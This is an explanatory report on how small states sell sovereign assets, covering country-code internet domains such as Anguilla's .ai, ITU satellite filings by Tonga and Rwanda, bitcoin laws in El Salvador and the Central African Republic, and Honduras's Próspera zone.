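The regulator has been slow to start. Trade publications expected it to open in late 2026, but around the start of December Grenada's prime minister, Dickon Mitchell, was still describing a potential site for its office. Grenada had published the *Grenada Citizenship by Investment (Amendment) Bill, 2026* in July to bring its existing citizenship programme into line with the regulator's standards.

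The regulator may not operate for long. Antigua, Dominica and Saint Kitts will stop taking applications in early 2029. Grenada has asked the EU to let it continue until at least 2032, and Saint Lucia is still negotiating. Under Grenada's bill, the law giving the regulator its powers there will lapse once all five countries have ended their programmes.

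## How do small states earn money from internet domains and satellite filings?

Internet domains and places in the queue for satellite orbits take much less work to sell than passports, which require agents, background checks and a minister's approval. This is because international technical bodies allot domains and orbital places by country and treat a small state much like a large one. Anguilla now gets about two-fifths of its government revenue from its internet domain. Tonga has held some of the most valuable satellite positions over Asia, but most of its largest payment for one of them went to a company controlled by a princess.

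### From a country list to a web address

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a list of two-letter codes for countries and territories, based mainly on United Nations sources. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the top level of the internet's naming system, uses these codes to create country-code domains, so it does not have to judge claims to statehood. Jon Postel, who ran IANA for many years, wrote in a 1994 memo that it was "not in the business of deciding what is and what is not a country". Anguilla has .ai and Taiwan has .tw, but Somaliland has no country-code domain because ISO gives it no code.

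IANA then delegates each ending to a manager, which may be a ministry, a university, a non-profit or a company. The manager can keep the database of names itself or hire a registry operator, often a foreign firm. When a start-up in California buys a .ai address, it pays a retailer called a registrar. The registrar pays the registry operator a wholesale price, and the operator keeps a share and passes the rest to Anguilla.

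A government that manages its country's domain can change operators when the contract ends, just as it might change the firm running its ship registry. Changing the manager is much harder. A proposed manager must show IANA that it is technically competent and has the support of the government and local internet users, and IANA normally wants the existing manager's consent too. This has caused trouble because Postel often gave domains to the first competent volunteer, and some governments later discovered that a foreigner controlled a domain that had become valuable.

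A government can also lose its domain if ISO removes the country's code. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit responsible for IANA, then retires the domain, normally within five years. The Netherlands Antilles lost .an this way in 2015.

A customer who buys a country-code domain gets a web address but no legal tie to the country. The country's rules can still affect the customer. In 2024, Afghanistan's Taliban government suspended queer.af, the address of a social media site for LGBT people.

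### Anguilla's windfall

Anguilla's internet domain, .ai, is also the abbreviation for artificial intelligence, so its domain income rose with the industry. The figures below are in Eastern Caribbean dollars, at EC$2.70 to the US dollar.

| Period | Revenue from .ai (EC$ million) |
|---|---:|
| 2023 | 86.8 |
| 2024 | 104.3 |
| 2025 | 230.5 |
| January to June 2026 | 196.8 |

Anguilla earned EC$230 million from .ai domains in 2025, according to Anguilla Focus' *.ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025*. That was about US$85 million, or more than US$5,000 for each of the island's roughly 16,000 residents. The government had expected EC$132 million.

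The Government of Anguilla's *2026 Estimates of Recurrent Revenue, Expenditure & Capital* (2025) put the island's total recurrent revenue for 2025 at EC$560.4 million, of which .ai domain income would make up about 41%. All taxes together were expected to raise EC$289.3 million. In the government's *2026 Budget Address* (2025), Premier Cora Richardson Hodge said domain income had helped turn an expected deficit into a surplus, although slow spending on construction also helped.

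Identity Digital, an American company, signed a five-year agreement in October 2024 to manage registrations for Anguilla's .ai domain and took over the system in January 2025. It keeps a share of the revenue, which a former premier called a small percentage. Neither he nor the company disclosed the figure, so Anguillians can't easily judge whether the deal is good. The island probably had a strong bargaining position, because demand for .ai was already high and other operators could have run the database.

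Anguilla's income from .ai addresses is less secure than it looks from the annual totals. Monthly revenue peaked at EC$39.3 million in March 2026 and had fallen by about a quarter by June, according to Anguilla Focus' *.ai revenue on course to surpass 2025 after half-year total hits EC$196.8m* (2026). Even so, the first half of the year brought in 85% of the previous year's total. Existing customers will usually pay to renew an address that appears on their products and email, which should soften a fall in demand. But many people buy .ai names hoping to resell them, and they would have little reason to renew if the names went out of fashion.

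The government planned to spend EC$233 million on capital projects in 2026, far more than the year before. This is a fairly sensible use of a windfall, because a government can postpone an airport extension more easily than it can cut nurses' salaries.

### Tuvalu, Niue and Tokelau

Tuvalu, a Pacific state with around 10,000 people, owns the internet domain .tv. In 2000 it signed a deal with an American start-up that promised $50 million over about a decade, and used some of the early money to pay the costs of joining the United Nations. Verisign, an American registry company, later bought the start-up and paid Tuvalu a few million dollars a year. In 2021 Tuvalu moved the contract to GoDaddy, another American company, reportedly for about $10 million a year.

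Tuvalu's domain income has been much steadier than Anguilla's. A fixed fee protects a government if demand falls, but the operator keeps most of the gain if demand rises. Tuvalu signed its early contracts before video streaming became common, so it probably charged too little. It could raise the fee only when a contract expired and rival companies bid for the next one.

Niue, another Pacific island, has no contract to renegotiate because the state never sold the rights to its domain ending, .nu. The ending is popular in Sweden because *nu* means "now" in Swedish. Bill Semich, an American entrepreneur, obtained the authority to run it in 1997 through an organisation he had set up, and he used some of the proceeds to provide internet access on the island. In 2013 the Swedish Internet Foundation, which also runs Sweden's own .se, took over running .nu. Niue says that others have taken the income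 from a national asset without its consent, and in 2018 it sued the foundation in a Swedish court. Semich's defenders can reply that he built a business from an ending that nobody on Niue was using.

Local control doesn't guarantee the public will benefit either. From 1997, a company called Tonic sold Tonga's .to names to foreigners at $100 for the first two years, under an exclusive agreement with the Tongan state. Tonic's main owner was the crown prince, who was also foreign minister.

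Freenom, a company based in the Netherlands, ran the domain endings of Mali, Gabon, the Central African Republic, Equatorial Guinea and Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of about 1,500 people. Most names were free for the first year. When a customer abandoned a name or broke the rules, Freenom could take it back and earn money by showing advertisements to anyone who still visited the address. Tokelau's .tk became one of the largest country-code domains in the world.

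The free names also attracted criminals, since a fraudster who loses a free address can replace it in minutes. Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued Freenom over addresses that imitated its brands, and Freenom stopped accepting new registrations in early 2023. It settled the case in February 2024 and announced that it would leave the domain business. Gabon had already moved .ga to a new operator, which deleted millions of Freenom's registrations.

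Security companies had come to treat these domain endings as suspicious, so emails from honest Gabonese businesses with .ga addresses were more likely to go to spam folders. A permissive ship registry similarly harms careful owners who fly the same flag.

### How a government files for a satellite

Satellites that use the same frequencies can interfere with each other's signals if they are too close together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps an international register to prevent this. A company cannot apply directly and needs a national government to send the satellite filing. Only recognised sovereign states can file, as both sides accepted in the Supreme Court of Tonga case *Public Service Association Incorporation v Kingdom of Tonga* (2018). Anguilla can sell its own web addresses but has to file for satellites through Britain.

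The filing describes the planned orbits, frequencies and signal strength. The ITU publishes it, and other governments respond if they expect interference with their own systems. In many frequency bands, earlier filings have priority. If Tonga files for a position in March and Indonesia files for the same one in June, Indonesia has to design its satellite around Tonga's, or persuade Tonga to accept some interference. Other bands have no fixed order of priority, so operators have to work out an arrangement among themselves.

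The operator has seven years from the filing to put a working satellite into the right orbit and keep it there for 90 days. If it misses this deadline, the filing loses its priority and the ITU must cancel the entries it has published. In December 2025 the ITU notified governments about filings whose seven years would end in the second half of 2026 (ITU, 2025).

A single satellite was once enough to preserve the rights to a constellation of thousands. In 2019 the ITU's members therefore agreed on milestones for constellations in certain frequency bands. An operator has to deploy 10% of the satellites within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50% within five years and all of them within seven, so a constellation can take fourteen years to complete. An operator that misses the first milestone can keep at most ten times as many satellites in its filing as it has deployed. If it filed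 for 1,000 and has deployed 60, its filing is reduced to 600.

These rules still applied in late 2026. Governments can revise them at the World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027.

### Tonga's sixteen slots

Tonga's satellite business began with Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation. Van Fossen's *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (1999) describes how he learned the system's weakness from experience. In 1985 the US communications regulator withdrew his company's permission for two orbital positions because the company lacked the money to use them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), by contrast, let any member state reserve a position without paying a fee or proving that it could afford a satellite.

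The most valuable positions at the time were in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite matches the Earth's rotation and so appears to stay still in the sky. There were about 180 usable slots. Nilson persuaded Tonga's king to claim some, and by March 1990 Tonga had registered claims to sixteen unoccupied slots, from which a satellite could reach most of Asia. Leasing them at about $2 million each would have brought in $32 million a year. A private company, Tongasat, became Tonga's exclusive agent.

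Intelsat and several of its member governments objected that Tonga was hoarding orbital slots to rent them out. In 1991 Tonga gave up its other claims in return for keeping six slots, and it soon added three more, which made it the sixth-largest holder in the world.

Tonga's orbital slots lowered prices. Rimsat, an American company, leased several of them and filled them with cheap Russian satellites. Capacity cost as little as $700,000 a year per transponder, less than half the usual rate. Van Fossen suspects that Tonga gave more offence by undercutting established operators than by hoarding slots.

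Tonga had much less success defending its rights. An Indonesian company moved a satellite into one of the slots in 1992, and Tonga threatened to jam Indonesian satellites in return. The two countries argued for years before adjusting their satellites so that both could stay. Meanwhile Rimsat went bankrupt, and in 1995 its Russian supplier took over the two satellites still in Tongan slots, ignoring an American court order. The ITU cannot enforce its rules itself and relies on national regulators, so priority is most useful against a government that expects to need the same rules later.

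To keep an orbital slot, a state also needs a satellite to put in it. In the early 2000s Tongasat bought an old second-hand satellite, renamed it ESIAFI-1 and moved it to 70 degrees east. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reports that doubters could see it as a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the slot.

In 2006 Tongasat discovered that a Chinese state agency had put a satellite at 130 degrees east, where Tonga had priority. Tonga asked for $75 million and eventually gave up its priority for $49.9 million, which China insisted on paying as grant aid. Tongasat benefited from 93% of the money. Princess Salote Pilolevu Tuita, a daughter of the king who had approved the venture, owned 80% of the company.

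Tongasat had paid for years of negotiations, and the prime minister who approved the split thought the original contract was unfair because the company bore all the expenses. But the court ruled in 2018 that the payments were unlawful. In its declarations, published on PacLII, an online library of Pacific law, the court treated the second instalment as public money and found that Tongasat had no right to any of the first. According to RNZ (2019), the company appealed, and both it and its supporters denied wrongdoing.

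Tonga returned to the business on a far larger scale in October 2023, when SpaceX filed through it for 29,988 low-orbit satellites. De Selding reports in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home* that the network is called ESIAFI II and would use very high frequencies known as the W-band. SpaceX was already launching more satellites than anyone else, so it was far more likely to use its rights than Rimsat had been.

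### Rwanda and the million satellites

Rwanda made a much larger filing in September 2021, almost certainly for 337,320 satellites. Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021) gives 327,320, as did most news reports, but this seems to be a mistake. The same article describes 26 groups of 12,960 satellites, which add up to 336,960, plus a ring over the equator.

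Francis Ngabo, the head of Rwanda's space agency, presented the country's filing for 327,000 satellites as a national project. In Advanced Television's *Rwanda files with ITU for 327,000 satellites* (2021), he said that space was no longer reserved for a handful of countries. Media reports soon linked the filing to E-Space, a company in France founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In 2023 E-Space filed for 116,640 more satellites through France and told Advanced Television that its Rwandan filings were still active.

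E-Space planned far fewer satellites than Rwanda had filed for. According to The Conversation, Wyler spoke of "at least 30,000 satellites", and his director of product development spoke of "just a few thousand". If the milestones apply to all of Rwanda's filing, E-Space would need about 33,700 satellites in orbit by 2030 to keep it intact, roughly four times the number active in 2023.

In *One million (paper) satellites* (*Science*, 2023), Falle, Wright and colleagues searched the ITU's database for constellations of ten or more satellites filed between 2017 and 2022, and tried to exclude repeat filings for the same satellites. They found more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, more than 115 times the number then operating. Rwanda's filing was the largest, accounting for up to a third of the satellites.

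Falle and his co-authors think many of these satellites will most likely never fly. A company may ask for too many in order to impress investors, resell its rights or keep its options open. The researchers also suggest that companies choose countries by their fees and scrutiny, as shipowners do when they register ships. Papua New Guinea filed for the American company Omnispace, and Solomon Islands for the Australian company Fleet Space. But SpaceX also filed through Norway and Germany, and OneWeb through Britain, France and Mexico, so a foreign filing does not by itself mean that a company wants a lax regulator. Falle and his co-authors explicitly avoid accusing the smaller states of bad faith.

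Falle and colleagues conclude that the 2019 milestone rules have done little to discourage speculation, because governments filed for more than 900,000 of the satellites after adopting the rules. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since the first milestone for a constellation filed in 2020 falls in 2029, and companies may ask for fewer satellites once they see others lose their rights. Charging more for large filings would work faster, but ITU members have previously rejected fees meant to deter over-filing.

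Large states have since begun filing on a similar scale. China filed for about 203,000 satellites in December 2025. A lawyer writing for SatNews argues that such filings burden rivals even if China launches nothing, because other operators have to design their systems around the proposed satellites. He blames Western companies for starting the practice through Tonga and Rwanda. If he is right, the filings a small state can sell could soon be worth less, because a place in the queue behind 200,000 Chinese satellites gives its holder little protection.

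### What the operator gets

A satellite operator that files through a small state gets a place in the ITU's queue and can choose its regulator. It may pay lower fees, answer fewer questions about its finances and get a quicker decision. A government with few other operators may also give its one large client more attention at the ITU than the US government would.

The filing still belongs to the state, as the case of Rivada Space Networks shows. Rivada, a German subsidiary of an American company, planned to launch about 600 satellites using Liechtenstein's filings. Liechtenstein's backing was valuable at first. Via Satellite's *ITU Waives Rivada Constellation Deadline* (2023) reports that the ITU's Radio Regulations Board excused Rivada from the 10% milestone in 2023, leaving it with deadlines in mid and late 2026 to launch half of the constellation. But SatNews' *Forrester's Digest* (2025)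 reports that Rivada had lost its Liechtenstein rights two years later.

Liechtenstein then gave the filings to Mountain Ridge AG, according to its Office for Communications' *Decision on the provisional allocation of frequencies* (2026). The company has to launch the satellites, meet the 50% milestone and negotiate with other operators at its own expense. A company that takes over a filing late keeps its early date but also its original deadline, which in this case was too close for Mountain Ridge to do all this. Liechtenstein asked the board for more time in June 2026, according to ITU's *Additional delayed submission by the Administration of Liechtenstein* (2026).

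An ITU filing doesn't replace other countries' licences, and the operator still has to find a rocket. Rivada needed New Zealand's permission for its first two satellites, one of which it named *Fürstentum Liechtenstein 1*, after the principality. The *Permitting Decision Summary* from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) records that the minister for space approved each of them.

A filing also does not let the operator serve customers. Each country decides who may transmit to and from its territory, so a constellation registered through Tonga needs American approval to sell internet access in Texas. Viasat's *Market Access for Satellite Services in the New Space Age* (2026) urges governments to use this power and to stop deferring to ITU filings when large constellations ask for access. Viasat competes with those constellations, but governments do have this power. SpaceX has asked the US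 regulator to approve 100,000 satellites that would use W-band frequencies, among others, according to Fierce Network's *SpaceX files FCC request for 100,000 Starlink satellites*. If the world's largest satellite operator has to ask Washington, a smaller one is unlikely to avoid the regulators of its main markets by filing through Tonga.

### Who pays if a satellite does damage?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. The Liability Convention of 1972 requires the launching state to pay compensation for damage. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can have several launching states, and a victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

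A launching state has to pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight even if nobody was careless. It has to pay for a collision in orbit only if the victim proves fault. The best-known claim followed the 1978 crash of Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for.

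Filing with the ITU does not by itself make a government a launching state, so Tonga's exposure to a SpaceX accident is probably small. As long as the rockets take off from the United States, a victim could claim from the US government. But the convention does not define what it means to procure a launch. A victim might argue that a government that sponsored a constellation, licensed it and collected fees from it had procured its launch. The argument would be stronger if the operator were a local company, because the state would clearly have had a duty to supervise it.

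A small government can protect itself by making the operator buy insurance and promise to cover any claim. That promise offers little protection if the operator is a shell company or goes bankrupt, as Rimsat did. Supervision is harder, since a state that attracts operators by asking few questions may have nobody qualified to check whether thousands of satellites can avoid a collision.

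## What happened when El Salvador and the Central African Republic adopted bitcoin?

El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in September 2021, and in April 2022 the Central African Republic became the second country to do so. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no issuer. A worldwide network of computers keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns each coin. Both governments hoped the laws would attract foreigners who would pay for things such as licences, residence and land. Foreigners did not pay for the laws themselves, as shipowners pay to register a ship under a country's flag.

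### What legal-tender status does

Legal tender is money that a creditor has to accept in payment of a debt. If a tenant who owes $500 in rent offers legal tender, the landlord can't refuse it and then sue for non-payment. In many countries a shop can still turn it down, because a customer who hasn't bought anything yet owes no debt.

Article 7 of El Salvador's 2021 bitcoin law required every business to accept bitcoin from any customer who offered it. The main exemption was for people without the necessary technology. Salvadorans could also pay their taxes in bitcoin. The US dollar, the country's currency since 2001, remained legal tender alongside bitcoin.

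El Salvador's law also arguably turned bitcoin into money under American commercial law, which defined money as a medium of exchange that a domestic or foreign government had adopted. This created a problem for American lenders, because a lender who takes money as collateral usually has to hold it physically, which is impossible with bitcoin. In 2022, the drafters of the model commercial code fixed the problem by excluding digital currencies that existed before a government adopted them from the definition of money.

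### What crypto firms want from a small state

A licence is usually more useful than legal-tender status to a firm that issues or trades digital tokens, because the firm can then name a regulator when a bank asks who supervises it. El Salvador passed a separate law in January 2023 that set up a digital-assets regulator and gave token issuers tax exemptions. In December 2023 it began offering residence, with a route to citizenship, to people who invested $1 million in bitcoin or in a token issued by the company Tether.

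Tether issues the most widely used dollar-pegged token. In January 2025 the company, then incorporated in the British Virgin Islands, announced that it had obtained a licence in El Salvador and would move its headquarters there. Its affiliate Bitfinex, a crypto exchange, moved its derivatives business from Seychelles to El Salvador the same month.

About two weeks after Tether's announcement, El Salvador's legislature removed the most important parts of the bitcoin law. This probably did Tether little harm, because its licence came from the 2023 law. But a Salvadoran licence has the same limitation as a Tongan satellite filing. The European Union requires issuers of dollar-pegged tokens to get authorisation inside the EU before offering them to the public there.

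### Chivo and its $30 bonus

President Nayib Bukele presented bitcoin as a way to help Salvadorans without bank accounts. The government launched a phone app called Chivo, which held both bitcoin and dollars. IFLScience reports that the app charged no transaction fees and that users got $30 for downloading it. They could also get discounted petrol.

The best evidence on what people did with the Chivo app comes from Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2023), in *Are cryptocurrencies currencies?*. They worked with the polling firm CID-Gallup to interview a nationally representative sample of adults in 1,800 households face to face in February 2022. An online survey would have missed many of the people Chivo was supposed to help.

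More than two-thirds of respondents had heard of Chivo, but most of those who downloaded it soon stopped using it. According to NBER's research summary *El Salvador's Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender*, more than 60% of early downloaders made no transaction after spending the bonus, and another 20% had not spent it yet. If these groups don't overlap, fewer than a fifth of early downloaders had become regular users. Very few households had joined since the start of 2022. The most active users were mostly young, educated men who already had bank accounts.

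Alvarez and his co-authors found that privacy concerns were a key barrier to adoption. This makes sense, since the government ran the Chivo app and cash leaves no record. Because the app also held dollars, figures on its use probably overstate how many people paid with bitcoin.

Businesses in El Salvador were also reluctant to use bitcoin. The law required them to accept it, but only 20% said they did, according to *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025), a preprint that is strongly critical of bitcoin. The government would have needed inspectors to enforce the law, and it made little effort to do so.

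### The IMF's conditions

El Salvador gave up the core of its bitcoin law to get a loan. In December 2024 the IMF (2024) announced a preliminary agreement to lend it about $1.4 billion. In return, the government would make accepting bitcoin voluntary, collect taxes only in dollars, limit its own dealings in bitcoin and gradually withdraw from Chivo.

The legislature amended the law in January 2025. The following month the IMF (2025) approved the 40-month programme and released the first $113 million. It expected the programme to attract other lenders and bring total financing to more than $3.5 billion. The IMF pays in instalments after reviewing the borrower's progress, so it could keep applying pressure after the amendments had passed.

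News reports disagree about whether bitcoin is still legal tender in El Salvador. Caracol Radio's *Bukele niega haber transferido todas las reservas de bitcoin de El Salvador* (2026) says the government withdrew the status, while The Tico Times' *IMF Agrees to Unlock $140 Million for El Salvador After Bitcoin Reforms* says it ended only "mandatory" legal tender. The difference has little practical importance, because creditors can refuse bitcoin either way.

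By September 2026 a private operator owned most of Chivo and controlled it. The government kept a minority stake and remained responsible for safeguarding customers' assets, so it may still face the consequences if those assets go missing.

### Is the government still buying bitcoin?

El Salvador's bitcoin reserve kept growing after the IMF deal. Ibarra (2026) reports in *El Salvador no compra bitcoins, sino que recibe "donaciones privadas"* that the government had said since November 2022 that it was buying one bitcoin a day with state funds. By September 2026 it held more than 7,764 coins, worth over $627 million. Buying one a day since November 2022 would have added about 1,400, so most of the reserve must have come from other purchases or gifts.

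The government's account of the purchases has changed. In March 2025, Bukele insisted that they would not stop. In a letter made public in July 2025, his finance minister and central bank head told the IMF that the public sector's holdings had not changed. In September 2026, Caracol Radio reported that the government had shown the IMF that private donations, not public money, were paying for the continuing purchases.

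Even so, El Salvador missed the programme's target on bitcoin accumulation. Infobae's *FMI aprueba nuevo desembolso de USD 138 millones tras revisar el acuerdo* (2026) reports that the IMF waived the breach on 1 October 2026 and released about $138 million. The government told the IMF that it did not plan for the public sector to buy more bitcoin, except with documented donations.

The donations account and the missed target can both be true if the limit covers all bitcoin the state acquires, no matter who pays. But donations are also a problem because a crypto firm that needs a licence has a reason to give money to the government that issues it. The public would need to know who the donors are to judge whether they got anything in return.

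### Remittances, tourism and investment

Bukele predicted that bitcoin would save Salvadorans abroad about $400 million a year in fees on the money they send home. Remittances reached a record in 2025, according to the IMF (2025), but very little of the money seems to have been sent as bitcoin. In February 2022, when Chivo was still new, about 1.6% of remittances arrived through digital wallets, according to the central bank. Senders may not want to risk bitcoin losing value before their relatives can spend it, and the relatives often need cash.

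Tourism also grew, but improved safety explains the national increase much better than bitcoin does. In March 2022 Bukele began a mass crackdown on gangs that sharply reduced the murder rate but jailed tens of thousands of people without normal legal protections. Countries were also reopening after the pandemic. The government credited bitcoin with part of the increase, and bitcoin enthusiasts did visit, especially the beach town of El Zonte.

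The evidence on investment in El Salvador is mixed. The IMF projected growth of around 4% in 2025, with strong investment, and Infobae reports that the IMF attributed the economy's performance to better security and investor confidence. Tether's move is a success for the licensing regime, though a company of its kind can have its headquarters in a country without employing many people there. The government planned to issue a $1 billion bond in 2022 to pay for a "Bitcoin City", but repeatedly postponed it.

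Critics also claim more than they can prove. The anti-bitcoin preprint cites estimates that adoption reduced investment and harmed the labour market. These estimates come from comparing El Salvador's changes over time with those of other countries. This method can't reliably isolate the law's effect, because only one country in the comparison adopted bitcoin, and its pandemic recovery and gang crackdown happened in the same period.

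### The Central African Republic and Sango

Far fewer people could have used bitcoin in the Central African Republic than in El Salvador. Only 15.7% of the population had electricity and fewer than 40% had mobile subscriptions, according to *Behind the blockchain* (2025), a report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva. Income per head was $467.

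GI-TOC argues that the law was really meant for foreigners. President Faustin-Archange Touadéra relied on the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, for protection. Central African banks sent transfers through France, which blocked Russian payments, and Central African and Russian officials discussed this problem at a 2017 meeting. Touadéra later called cryptocurrency "the alternative to cash". GI-TOC suggests that avoiding the banks was one possible motive for the law, but the evidence is circumstantial.

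In July 2022 the government began selling its own token, Sango Coin. Foreigners who bought enough and agreed to hold it were supposed to get more than a speculative investment:

| Benefit | Price in US dollars | Minimum holding period |
|---|---:|---:|
| Citizenship | 60,000 | 5 years |
| E-residency | 6,000 | 3 years |
| A plot of land | 10,000 | 10 years |

The citizenship was cheap compared with the Caribbean programmes, but it would have been much less useful for travel. The buyer also took on the risk that Sango Coin would become worthless before the holding period ended.

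The Constitutional Court ruled in August 2022 that selling citizenship, e-residency or land for cryptocurrency was unconstitutional. The government insisted that the April bitcoin law was still valid and continued to promote Sango. GI-TOC could not establish whether anyone had obtained citizenship through the scheme.

The Central African Republic's government aimed to sell 210 million tokens within a year. Buyers took about 10% of them, for less than €2 million. Selling every token at the same average price would have raised only about €20 million. The promised "crypto city" and "crypto island" were never built, and the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) could not determine what happened to the investors' money.

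In March 2023, the Central African Republic's parliament ended bitcoin's status as legal tender and made accepting cryptocurrency optional. But in July it passed a law allowing the state to issue digital tokens representing rights to land, minerals and forests. GI-TOC considers this an apparent breach of the court's ruling. A disputed referendum the same month removed presidential term limits and weakened the court.

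### The president's memecoin

Touadéra announced a second token, $CAR, on 9 February 2025. It was a memecoin, a speculative token with little practical use that usually depends on online publicity or a famous name. He called it an experiment in using a meme to unite people and support national development. Within hours, the domain registrar suspended the project's web address for abuse, and detection tools flagged a video of Touadéra launching the coin as AI-generated.

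The tokens' total market value briefly passed $900 million, then fell by more than 75%. By early 2026 it was about $3.5 million, according to MEXC's *Central African Republic Meme Price Today*, and each token had lost more than 99% of its peak price.

In May 2025 Touadéra said he had signed a decree putting 1,700 hectares near the capital, Bangui, up for sale as 99-year concessions payable in $CAR. A buyer needed only an email address and some cryptocurrency. By November the scheme had sold 122 of a planned 5,900 plots, for about $38,308. Buyers can't resell until every plot is sold, and nobody knows whether a court would accept their digital certificates as proof of a right to the land.

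These sales make GI-TOC's warning that criminals could use tokens to take control of land and resources seem less urgent, because large sums are hard to launder in such a small market. The danger would be greater if the government carried out its October 2025 plan to sell mining rights the same way, since gold and diamond concessions are worth far more than undeveloped plots.

### Who made money?

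Minutes before $CAR launched, a digital wallet linked to its anonymous developer bought 79.3% of the tokens for about $16,600. At the early 2026 price, the same number of tokens would be worth around $2.8 million on paper, but the owner could not have sold them for close to that amount because only about $14,600 of $CAR traded each day. The best opportunity to profit was during the first weekend, when Touadéra's posts brought in buyers.

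GI-TOC found that a small group of traders made large profits almost immediately after Touadéra shared the token's address. Blockchain records show every transaction but not who controls the wallets, so GI-TOC could not establish whether the developer or these traders had links to the president's circle. It also found no evidence that money from $CAR entered the national budget or benefited COMIGEM, the state minerals company involved in the launch.

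More is known about some of the people around the earlier Sango project. GI-TOC describes Nicolae Bogdan Buzaianu, a Swiss-Romanian businessman, as one of the project's architects. Swiss prosecutors had opened an investigation into his activities in the Gambia but had not charged him by December 2025. Émile Parfait Simb, a Cameroonian crypto promoter with a fraud conviction in Benin, held a government position and a Central African diplomatic passport in 2022. His exact role in the country's crypto schemes is unclear.

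### Why El Salvador came out better

El Salvador's government could put an app on many people's phones within months and set up a regulator that a large company was willing to use. The country also had less legal trouble with its neighbours. It had adopted the dollar on its own and belonged to no monetary union, so no regional central bank could object to a second currency.

The Central African Republic and five other countries share the CFA franc, which their regional central bank issues. The bank and the regional banking commission warned that the 2022 bitcoin law violated the country's treaty obligations and threatened the region's financial stability. The IMF's *Central African Republic* (2023) also urged the country to resolve the legal uncertainties the law had created within the monetary union. In effect, the government was offering foreigners the use of a monetary power it had already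 agreed to share with its neighbors.

Both governments backed down under pressure from lenders, but El Salvador got much more in return. Its $1.4 billion IMF loan is more than twice the value of its bitcoin reserve, which it has also kept. The Central African Republic had no IMF support in September 2026, according to Africa Intelligence's *Finance minister juggles delicate budget equation* (2026). After a failed bond issue in August, its finance minister was trying to borrow up to 27 billion CFA francs (about €41 million) on the regional market, roughly twenty times what Sango raised.

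## Can a company obtain territory with its own laws?

From 2013 Honduras let private companies set up zones for employment and economic development (ZEDEs), small areas with their own administration and much of their own law. The best known, Próspera, still operates on the Caribbean island of Roatán, although Congress repealed the ZEDE law in 2022 and the Supreme Court declared it void in 2024.

### From a foreign guarantor to a private promoter

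The idea came from the American economist Paul Romer, who proposed "charter cities" in 2009. As la diaria's *Próspera* summarises it, a developing country would hand the administration of thinly populated land to a different set of institutions to stimulate growth. In Romer's version, the host country supplied the land, and a richer, well-governed country acted as guarantor and enforced the rules. For example, an investor who distrusted Honduran judges might still build a factory if Canadian judges would hear any disputes.

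Critics thought this looked like colonial rule. The guarantor would also have taken responsibility for a distant city in return for very little, and no government took on the role.

Honduras passed its first charter-city law in 2011. Romer broke with the project in September 2012, after the government signed an agreement with a private developer without consulting the oversight commission he was supposed to chair. The Supreme Court struck down the law the next month. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) recounts that opponents had filed more than 50 challenges, and that in December Congress removed the four constitutional judges who had ruled against the law. In 2013, Congress passed a similar scheme, the ZEDE system.

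Private promoters now designed and financed the zones, and a Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP) supervised them. Honduras's president appointed the committee. Its first members included the American anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist and a son of Ronald Reagan, according to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*. CAMP was a poor substitute for Romer's guarantor, Canada, because it existed only under Honduran law. Whoever struck down that law would also abolish the committee.

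### What the ZEDE law transferred

The most detailed account of the law is the *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the pleading in which Honduras Próspera Inc., Próspera's promoter, claims about $1.63 billion in damages from Honduras. It is one side's argument, but it goes article by article through the 2013 constitutional amendment and the law that followed.

| Area | What a zone could do | What Honduras kept |
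|---|---|---|
| Law | Write civil and commercial rules, borrowing from foreign legal systems | Criminal law and the constitution's rules on territory and sovereignty |
| Disputes | Send contract and property cases to compulsory arbitration | Appointment of the zones' judges, from a list CAMP proposed |
| Taxes | Set and collect its own | 12% of the revenue |
| Land | Keep its own register | The power to expropriate land for a zone's expansion |
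| People | Register residents and companies | Passports, identity documents, elections, defence and foreign relations |

A zone that collected $10 million in taxes would have passed on $1.2 million, split equally among the courts, the armed forces, municipal projects and two funds for projects that Congress and the president chose.

Honduras kept less control over policing than the table suggests. In a report, the country's National Anti-Corruption Council objected that zones could run their own security forces, intelligence services and prisons, according to PeaceLink's summary in *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*.

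Creating a zone normally required a two-thirds vote in Congress and a local plebiscite. But neither was necessary where the population density was below the average for rural areas, and the 2013 law had already opened all such land in the departments along the Caribbean coast and the Gulf of Fonseca to zones. An owner there could bring a property into a zone with a declaration before a notary and an entry in the zone's register. A company could therefore buy land and change the law that applied to it without the neighbors' consent.

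The law also protected investors against a change of government. Repeal needed two-thirds of Congress, and even then investors and residents would keep their rights for at least ten years.

### How Próspera works

Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American investor, and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur, founded Honduras Próspera Inc. in 2017. CAMP approved their zone that December and its charter the following year. Their early backers included Pronomos Capital, a charter-city venture fund supported by the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. The company planned to earn money by developing property and charging residents for what it calls "governance-as-a-service".

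The zone's highest official is its technical secretary, whom CAMP appointed. Under the charter, the company chose four of the nine members of the zone's council, and residents and landowners elected the other five. New rules needed a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the company's four members could block any of them.

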